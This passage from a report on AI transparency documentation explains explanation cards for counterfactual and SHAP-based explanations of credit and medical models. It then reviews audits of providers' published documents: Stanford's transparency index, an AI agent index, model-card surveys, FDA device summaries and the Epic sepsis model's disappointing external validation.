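| Stability around the input | "My colleague can follow the same advice." | Everyone within some range around her is refused, but gets the loan after making the same change |

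Let x₀ be the applicant, x_C the suggested input and t the cut-off. The two kinds of stability then require, within a box of inputs around x_C and x₀ respectively,

$$f(x) \ge t \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x) < t \le f\big(x + (x_C - x_0)\big)$$

Günther and colleagues proved that, if the model could be any continuous function, a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative about how the model treats other applicants. Adding only a guarantee of monotonicity doesn't help, because it covers only people who match the suggested input exactly in everything except their balance, and a random draw contains no such people if the features are continuous. Either kind of stability is enough to make the counterfactual informative, because it covers a box of inputs that other applicants can fall into. The box could still be too small to be useful, so the card has to give its size.

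The example card comes from a decision tree trained on German credit records, with amounts in Deutsche Mark (DM). The tree rejects an applicant who has no savings, and the card recommends that she open a savings account and put 100 DM in it. Depositing more is fine, according to the card, but the advice holds only as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference, while a change in her job or in the number of people she supports may make the advice invalid. The card also states that applicants under 26.5 years old who have no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings would be rejected for the same reason and get the same advice.

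Without the card, she might open both accounts on the same visit to the bank and lose the benefit of the advice. A second card, for a model that predicts income, has an equally surprising condition. It suggests a master's degree and a 32-hour week, but the advice holds only if the person's education doesn't go beyond a master's, so a doctorate could undo it.

A provider can read these conditions directly from a decision tree, because each leaf covers a box of inputs. Suppose the leaf containing the suggested input covers approved applicants aged 30 to 40 with balances between $12,000 and $20,000. The applicant can then safely reapply at 34, but shouldn't assume that $21,000 would work. To find out who else can use her advice to add $10,000, the provider subtracts $10,000 from the approved balances, which gives $2,000 to $10,000. If her own leaf covers refused applicants aged 25 to 35 with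 less than $8,000, the two boxes overlap for people aged 30 to 35 with balances between $2,000 and $8,000, who would all get the loan by adding $10,000.

With a random forest, the provider could look for the region in which none of the trees changes its output. But with hundreds of trees, this region may be tiny. Finding a larger region that is still safe would take more work. Günther and colleagues computed the regions for their cards only for single trees.

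The loan card also needs better wording. The warning about jobs doesn't specify which jobs would cause a problem, although the provider could look this up in the tree. An applicant who is 26 can't tell whether the advice will still apply when she turns 27. The card has no expiry date, so she could follow the advice exactly and then apply after the provider has retrained the model.

### The heart-disease card

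The second main example is for a doctor who wants to understand a model's prediction of heart disease. The card checks whether the SHAP values for age reflect how the model's prediction would change if similar patients were older.

It first gives the patient's score, 0.565, and explains that the model classifies anyone with a positive score as sick. It doesn't warn that the score isn't a probability. If the score is on the log-odds scale, as is usual for this type of model, it corresponds to a probability of 64%.

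The card then lists the ranges covered by the 50 most similar patients in the data. They are all men, but their ages run from 29 to 62 and their cholesterol from 157 to 325 mg/dl, so a doctor may not consider them very similar. For each feature, a plot shows these patients' SHAP values as dots, with a line fitted through them.

Two dotted lines add information about the model's real behaviour. To draw them for age, the provider takes each patient, changes only his age and records how the output changes. It shifts the resulting curve so that it passes through his dot:

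$$c_i(a) = \phi_i + f(\text{patient } i \text{ at age } a) - f(\text{patient } i)$$

Here φᵢ is the patient's SHAP value for age. The two dotted lines mark the highest and lowest values of these curves at each age.

Suppose two patients are both 43 and each have a SHAP value of −0.20 for age. If their outputs at 53 would be 0.20 and 0.15 higher, their curves would reach 0.00 and −0.05, and the doctor could conclude that ten more years add between 0.15 and 0.20. But if the second patient's output fell by 0.30 instead, his curve would reach −0.50. The dotted lines would then be 0.50 apart, and the doctor couldn't tell from the dots whether ageing raises or lowers the prediction.

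Günther and colleagues show that, for the same model, the dotted lines can be close together for one patient's neighbours and far apart for another's. The provider therefore has to check the plots for each patient, rather than check once and print a general assurance in the manual. Sometimes the only useful instruction will be to ignore the plot.

The prototype documents set no limit on how far apart the lines can be, so the provider has to choose one. The provider also chooses the group of similar patients and could shrink it until the lines look reassuring. The lines cover only the patients in that group, so another patient within the same ranges could fall outside them. A doctor who only wants to know how age affects this patient's prediction would learn more from the patient's own curve, which doesn't require SHAP values.

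### How large the error can be

Günther and colleagues also worked out what a provider can guarantee about SHAP values. Suppose the provider guarantees that the SHAP values for income and balance each differ by at most 0.05 from those of the applicant who scored 0.31, for everyone within certain ranges around her, and that age has no effect. Each person's SHAP values and the model's average output add up to that person's score, so everyone in this group must score between 0.21 and 0.41. The bank then knows that the model refuses all of them, which makes the explanation informative.

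Another guarantee concerns the fitted lines on the heart-disease card. Adding up the lines for all features, together with the average output, gives a simple additive model g that imitates the real model f for similar patients. Let d be the number of features. If g uses the average SHAP value at each value of a feature, and the patients' SHAP values have a mean squared distance of at most ε from these averages, then

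$$E\big[(f(X)-g(X))^2\big] \le d^2\,\varepsilon$$

With 10 features and an ε of 0.0001, the limit on the squared error is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, so the typical error is at most √0.01 = 0.1. Each feature is typically off by √0.0001 = 0.01, and in the worst case all ten errors point in the same direction and add up to 0.1. With 20 features, the typical error could reach 0.2.

An error of 0.1 wouldn't change the classification of the patient who scored 0.565, but it could change the classification of a patient who scored 0.05. The limit applies to the average error over a group, so the error for an individual can be larger. Before it produces a card, the provider can use the measured error to find a group for which the plots are reasonably accurate.

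### What a manual should say about its explanation tool

Explanation cards are for people who have to act on an explanation. A risk team or an inspector who wants to reproduce the explanation also needs technical details. In July 2026 Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes feature attributions. The first three items define the question: the model and output being explained, what counts as a feature, and the comparison group. The next four cover the method, including how the tool treats unknown features, which mathematical properties it has, and how much random error sampling adds. The last three cover the evidence: a test with a scrambled model, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses.

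Sarpong and Commey's example for a credit-risk model takes only a few lines. The tool computes exact SHAP values for 14 features, with 1,000 training records as the comparison group. The example gives an infidelity score of 0.012 and includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. A loan officer wouldn't know what to do with either figure. The example also lacks a measure of stability, although one is on the checklist. The checklist doesn't cover counterfactuals. Sarpong and Commey present it as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

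The two proposals complement each other, and a provider could use both to write the part of its Article 13 manual that covers explanations. The entries below are for the credit formula, except where noted. The last row adds an expiry date, which neither proposal requires.

| What to state | Example | Where |
|---|---|---|
| The output that the tool explains | "The SHAP values divide up the sum z, not the score between 0 and 1." | Manual |
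| What counts as a feature | "Yearly income and account balance, each as one number." | Manual |
| The comparison group and the treatment of unknown features | "All 2026 applicants. The tool fills in unknown features from their records, even if the combination is unlikely." | Manual |
| Whether the values are exact | "Exact. Repeated runs give the same values." | Manual |
| Test results | "Changing a balance by $100 moves its SHAP value by 0.008 and doesn't affect the value for income." | Manual |
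| Known weaknesses | "An average balance gets a value of 0, although more savings would raise the score." | Manual |
| What the reader can conclude | "With your present income, any balance of $14,000 or more is enough." | Each explanation |
| What would undo the advice | "If your income falls, $14,000 will not be enough." | Each explanation |
| Who else can use the advice | "Refused applicants with at least your income and balance would also succeed by adding $10,000." | Each explanation |
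| When to ignore the explanation | For a more complex model: "Do not use the age plot for this applicant. The dotted lines are too far apart." | Each explanation |
| How long it remains valid | "This applies to version 4.2, which we will replace in January." | Each explanation |

### Limits of the cards

Günther and colleagues built the cards for tables of data, such as a bank's customer records, and don't offer a version for X-rays or for a language model that reads an applicant's whole file. Each tool and use needs its own design, because an applicant and a doctor ask different questions. The SHAP card is much more technical than the loan card, and Günther and colleagues hope other researchers will develop simpler ones.

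The provider has to do the calculations because it has access to the model. Once it has set them up, software can insert the results into a standard text, so the cost per applicant should be low. But the bank then depends on the provider's honesty. It can partly check a card by sending the model random inputs from the range where the advice supposedly holds. If the advice fails for 1% of that range, 300 random queries have a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure. The bank can run this test only if the card gives exact ranges, and passing it doesn't prove that the card is right.

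The biggest gap is the lack of user testing of the cards, which Günther and colleagues leave to future work. They do cite a study by VanNostrand and colleagues in which people found counterfactuals with ranges easier to understand than those with single values. Xuan and colleagues' results show why readers need help, but not that a card would provide it. The loan card is also several times longer than the advice it accompanies, so applicants may stop reading after the first paragraph.

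A bank could test this before it adopts the cards. It could give half of a group of volunteers the plain advice and the other half the full card, then ask both groups which of several plans would get the loan. Some plans should work and others, such as saving 100 DM and opening a checking account, should fail. If every plan failed, a card that merely made people doubt everything would appear to succeed.

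## Audits of the documentation that providers publish

Researchers check providers' published documents against a list of items and count the missing ones. They can't check documents that aren't public, such as the technical file for inspectors and, usually, the manual that a bank receives with a credit model. The largest audits therefore cover language models, AI agents and medical devices. These audits are better evidence of providers' habits than of what any one manual contains.

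### How Stanford's index awards points

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what went into a company's flagship model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use.

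Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team searched public sources for the other six. Two team members scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or add information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney lowest with 14 each. The table shows eight companies that the index also covered in 2024.

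| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |

The paper gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but only the figures in the table fit the published average.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs (66), sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers need more information than consumers because these customers take on some of the model's risks. If so, a bank that asks for documentation has a fair chance of getting it. But Amazon, which Wan and colleagues also group with the companies that sell mainly to businesses, scored only 39.

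### Whether companies became less open

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The fall in 2025 is partly due to changes in the index. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and nine were unchanged. Some became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point with an incomplete description of its model's capabilities, but now it has to list the ones it specifically optimised. Wan and colleagues also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5. The average for the eight companies in the table fell much less, from 53 to 47.

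Some companies did disclose less about their newer models, though, which stricter scoring can't explain. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. In 2025 neither company gave this information for its newer model. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, although it had published one for Llama 2.

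### What the documents leave out

Companies disclose their terms of use far more often than the evidence a buyer would need to check their claims.

| Information | Companies that disclose it (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Terms of use and a log of changes | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
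| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

The last row weakens the second row, because if the test questions were in the training data, a high score may show only that the model had memorised the answers. A bank choosing a language model should therefore compare candidates on its own past loan files, which are unlikely to be in anyone's training data.

At least six companies published no system for numbering and retiring model versions, so a bank may be unable to establish which version produced an old loan refusal. None of the 100 indicators measures whether a model's explanations are faithful, so IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that the reasons its model might give for refusing a loan are the real ones.

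Documentation for business software built on these models has even larger gaps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It has 45 entries for each agent, eight of them about safety and evaluation. Of the 240 safety entries, 135 were blank. Blanks made up 44% of these entries for chat assistants and 66% for business products, the kind a bank would probably buy.

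Only four of the 30 agents had a system card of their own. The others had only documents about the underlying model, or none. A model's card can't cover failures that depend on the agent's tools, such as searching the wrong register for an applicant's debts. Business vendors mostly documented compliance certificates and data security. HubSpot, for example, disclosed that an outside firm had tested the security of its Breeze agents, but didn't disclose the methods or results.

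### Counts of model cards

Model cards are also often incomplete. Most of the figures on them come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) sampled 378 cards and found that, on average, only 17% of sections had content that matched the model card standard. The sections on ethical considerations and on caveats were almost always missing.

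Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards in *What's documented in AI?* (2024). Developers filled in the training section most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often.

In a newer count of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% described the model's architecture and its evaluation metrics. About 60% mentioned uses to avoid, and only about 20% covered interpretability, including how to read an output. The three counts used different samples and categories, so comparing them doesn't show whether cards have improved.

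Publishing a model's weights doesn't fill these gaps. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases included the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

### Public summaries of medical devices

The US regulator, the FDA, publishes a summary for most AI devices it authorises. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* analysed 1,227 of these summaries, which averaged 11 pages. Researchers have also scored 1,012 summaries from before 2025 on whether they included 17 kinds of information about the model's development and performance. The average score was 3.3 out of 17, and it rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA issued guidelines on good practice in 2021. For over half of the devices, the summary gave no performance figure.

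The largest gap in this documentation is information about patient groups. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed the summaries for 691 devices. The study design was missing for 46.7% of the devices, and patient demographics were missing for 95.5%. A hospital couldn't use a summary without demographics to discover a fault like the age bias of the pneumonia model in Jabbour's trial.

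Newer devices are somewhat better documented. Of 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 15.5% had a summary that reported race or ethnicity, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. But fewer than a fifth had complete figures for both sensitivity (the share of sick patients the device flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it does not flag). A hospital needs both figures, since a device that flags every patient has perfect sensitivity.

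Evidence that devices help patients is rarer still. In August 2026 Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues published *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a census of devices authorised up to December 2025. They searched a trial registry and the medical literature for each device. According to the medical news service HealthDay, only 2.5% of the devices had a link to a registered prospective trial, and three studies measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Manufacturers may have run other trials without registering or publishing them.

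The FDA's reviewers see a longer file than the summary, so a manufacturer may have collected information that the summary leaves out. Two smaller studies suggest how much more a buyer could learn by asking. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 healthcare products at between 6.4% and 60.9% of the possible points. All 14 had a description of their inputs and outputs, but only five had any information on where the training data came from. The four products without a scientific publication scored lowest, which suggests that much of the useful information was in journals rather than in the companies' own documents.

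In *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness*, a similar questionnaire about three medical tools produced scores of 59%, 67% and 67%. Asking for information therefore seems to help, although about a third of it was still missing. Three tools are too few to establish a typical score.

Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, hypothesize that a summary can be full of technical and procedural detail but offer few ways to judge whether a device is fair. They note that this still needs testing.

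### The Epic sepsis model

Documentation can also include a performance figure that doesn't hold when the reader uses the model. In 2018 Epic, an American maker of patient-record software, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three sites. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they used, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

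Other hospitals had similar problems. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with more than 900,000 patients and calculated a combined figure of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites figures from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's figures may therefore have been accurate for its three sites but misleading for most of its customers.

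*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists possible causes. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Developers had also compared its predictions with a non-clinical definition of sepsis. A manual that explained the inputs and the definition would have given hospitals a reason to doubt the AUROC before they relied on it.

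Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to these results. The researchers cite a video meeting with Epic staff, not a published document, as their source for Epic's figures.

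A model with a good AUROC can still be hard for a hospital to use. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert cut-off of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use 37, so no single cut-off in a manual would have suited both. At Michigan, 1,345 of the 32,642 visits in the study involved sepsis. A cut-off of 14 would catch about 807 of these cases and miss about 538. It would also flag about 5,300 patients without sepsis, so only 13% of alerts would be correct.

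Even the 60% figure is favorable to the model, because the test excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. The researchers had followed Epic's advice to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count was available. If the excluded cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all the sepsis cases.

The new version replaces a logistic regression with a combination of many decision trees, which is much harder to follow. This doesn't refute Rudin's case for readable models, because Epic also addressed the earlier flaws and added local adjustment. It supports Ghassemi and colleagues' argument that hospitals should rely on rigorous validation, since testing on local patients exposed the problem without anyone having to explain individual alerts.

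### Whether buyers use the documents

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used Epic's new version, but more than 100 still used the original, even though its poor results had been public for four years and the replacement had existed for three. Some may have had good reasons to wait, such as the cost of switching, but publishing better evidence didn't lead all of them to act on it.

Many hospitals don't check a vendor's figures. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review, cites one survey in which 47.4% of hospitals did not assess accuracy and 51.4% had no procedure for assessing bias. In another, only 44% of hospitals checked for bias locally, although they used models from the company that supplied their health record system. A hospital that does no testing of its own has to rely on the vendor's documentation.

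People are less likely to read long documents. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that indexes 28 cards for advanced models, lists the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words, which would take almost two hours to read at 240 words a minute. Mitchell and colleagues intended a model card to fit on one or two pages.

A bank could give its officers a draft manual and ask them questions that the manual answers, as Xuan and colleagues did with explanations. If most officers can't find out what a score of 0.31 means, the provider should rewrite the manual before the bank signs.

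### What a point is worth

An index measures what developers disclose, not whether it is true. Staufer and colleagues recorded what developers had published and did not test the agents. If a developer publishes an AUROC of 0.83, such an index can give it the same credit whether other hospitals get 0.83 or 0.63.

The Stanford index also gives every indicator equal weight. A company that disclosed everything about its data, computing and costs, but nothing else, would score 34. OpenAI scored 35, with no more than three points from those topics. The scores would be almost the same, though the two companies' documents would have little in common. A bank should ignore the total and look up the indicators it needs.

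A company can even earn a point without giving buyers the information. Wan and colleagues award the point if the company explains that another firm, such as its cloud provider, holds the answer, and generally also if a contract forbids disclosure and the company is clear about the contract. Both rules are fair to companies that can't disclose the information.

Companies that wrote their own reports also scored about twice as high as those that left the work to the researchers. Writing a report let them reveal facts that were not yet public, but companies willing to write one may also be more open in general. IBM's answers mostly followed the format of the examples Wan and colleagues had sent out. A company can therefore raise its score by learning what the scorers want.

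Low scores can be wrong as well, because a searcher may miss a document. Wan and colleagues checked their own searches against those of an AI agent. For the six companies without a report of their own, the agent found information the team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the team found information the agent had missed on eight. They combined the results, but both searches probably missed some information. Staufer and colleagues asked the developers of the agents they studied for corrections, and only four of 30 sent substantive comments.

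### Why providers stay silent

Companies that withhold information most often cite trade secrets. Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 of the 100 indicators: the information was proprietary, and secrecy protected its competitive position. Google argued that competitors could work out its methods from the amount of computing power together with details of the model's design.

IBM and Writer published the computing power and cost of their models, so disclosure is possible. IBM put its cost at about $10 million, and Writer put its cost at $7–8 million. But a company that has spent far more on a leading model may have more to lose by disclosing these figures.

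Google also warned that attackers who knew its data sources could plant harmful material in them. This is a reasonable objection to publishing a list of websites, but a weak one to publishing error rates. Security concerns also don't always require secrecy, since eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their model's weights from theft.

Legal risk is another reason to withhold information, though companies are less likely to mention it. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data, and that publishing a model's risks could increase a company's liability if the model later harms someone.

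Some providers also lack the time or information to document their systems. One company declined to take part in the Stanford index because its team was too busy to write a report. In the pilot with three medical tools, the main obstacles were business constraints and limited information about third-party datasets.

These reasons apply mostly to how a provider built its model. They are much weaker for the facts a bank needs from a manual, such as error rates and the meaning of a score, because those facts would not let a competitor copy the model.
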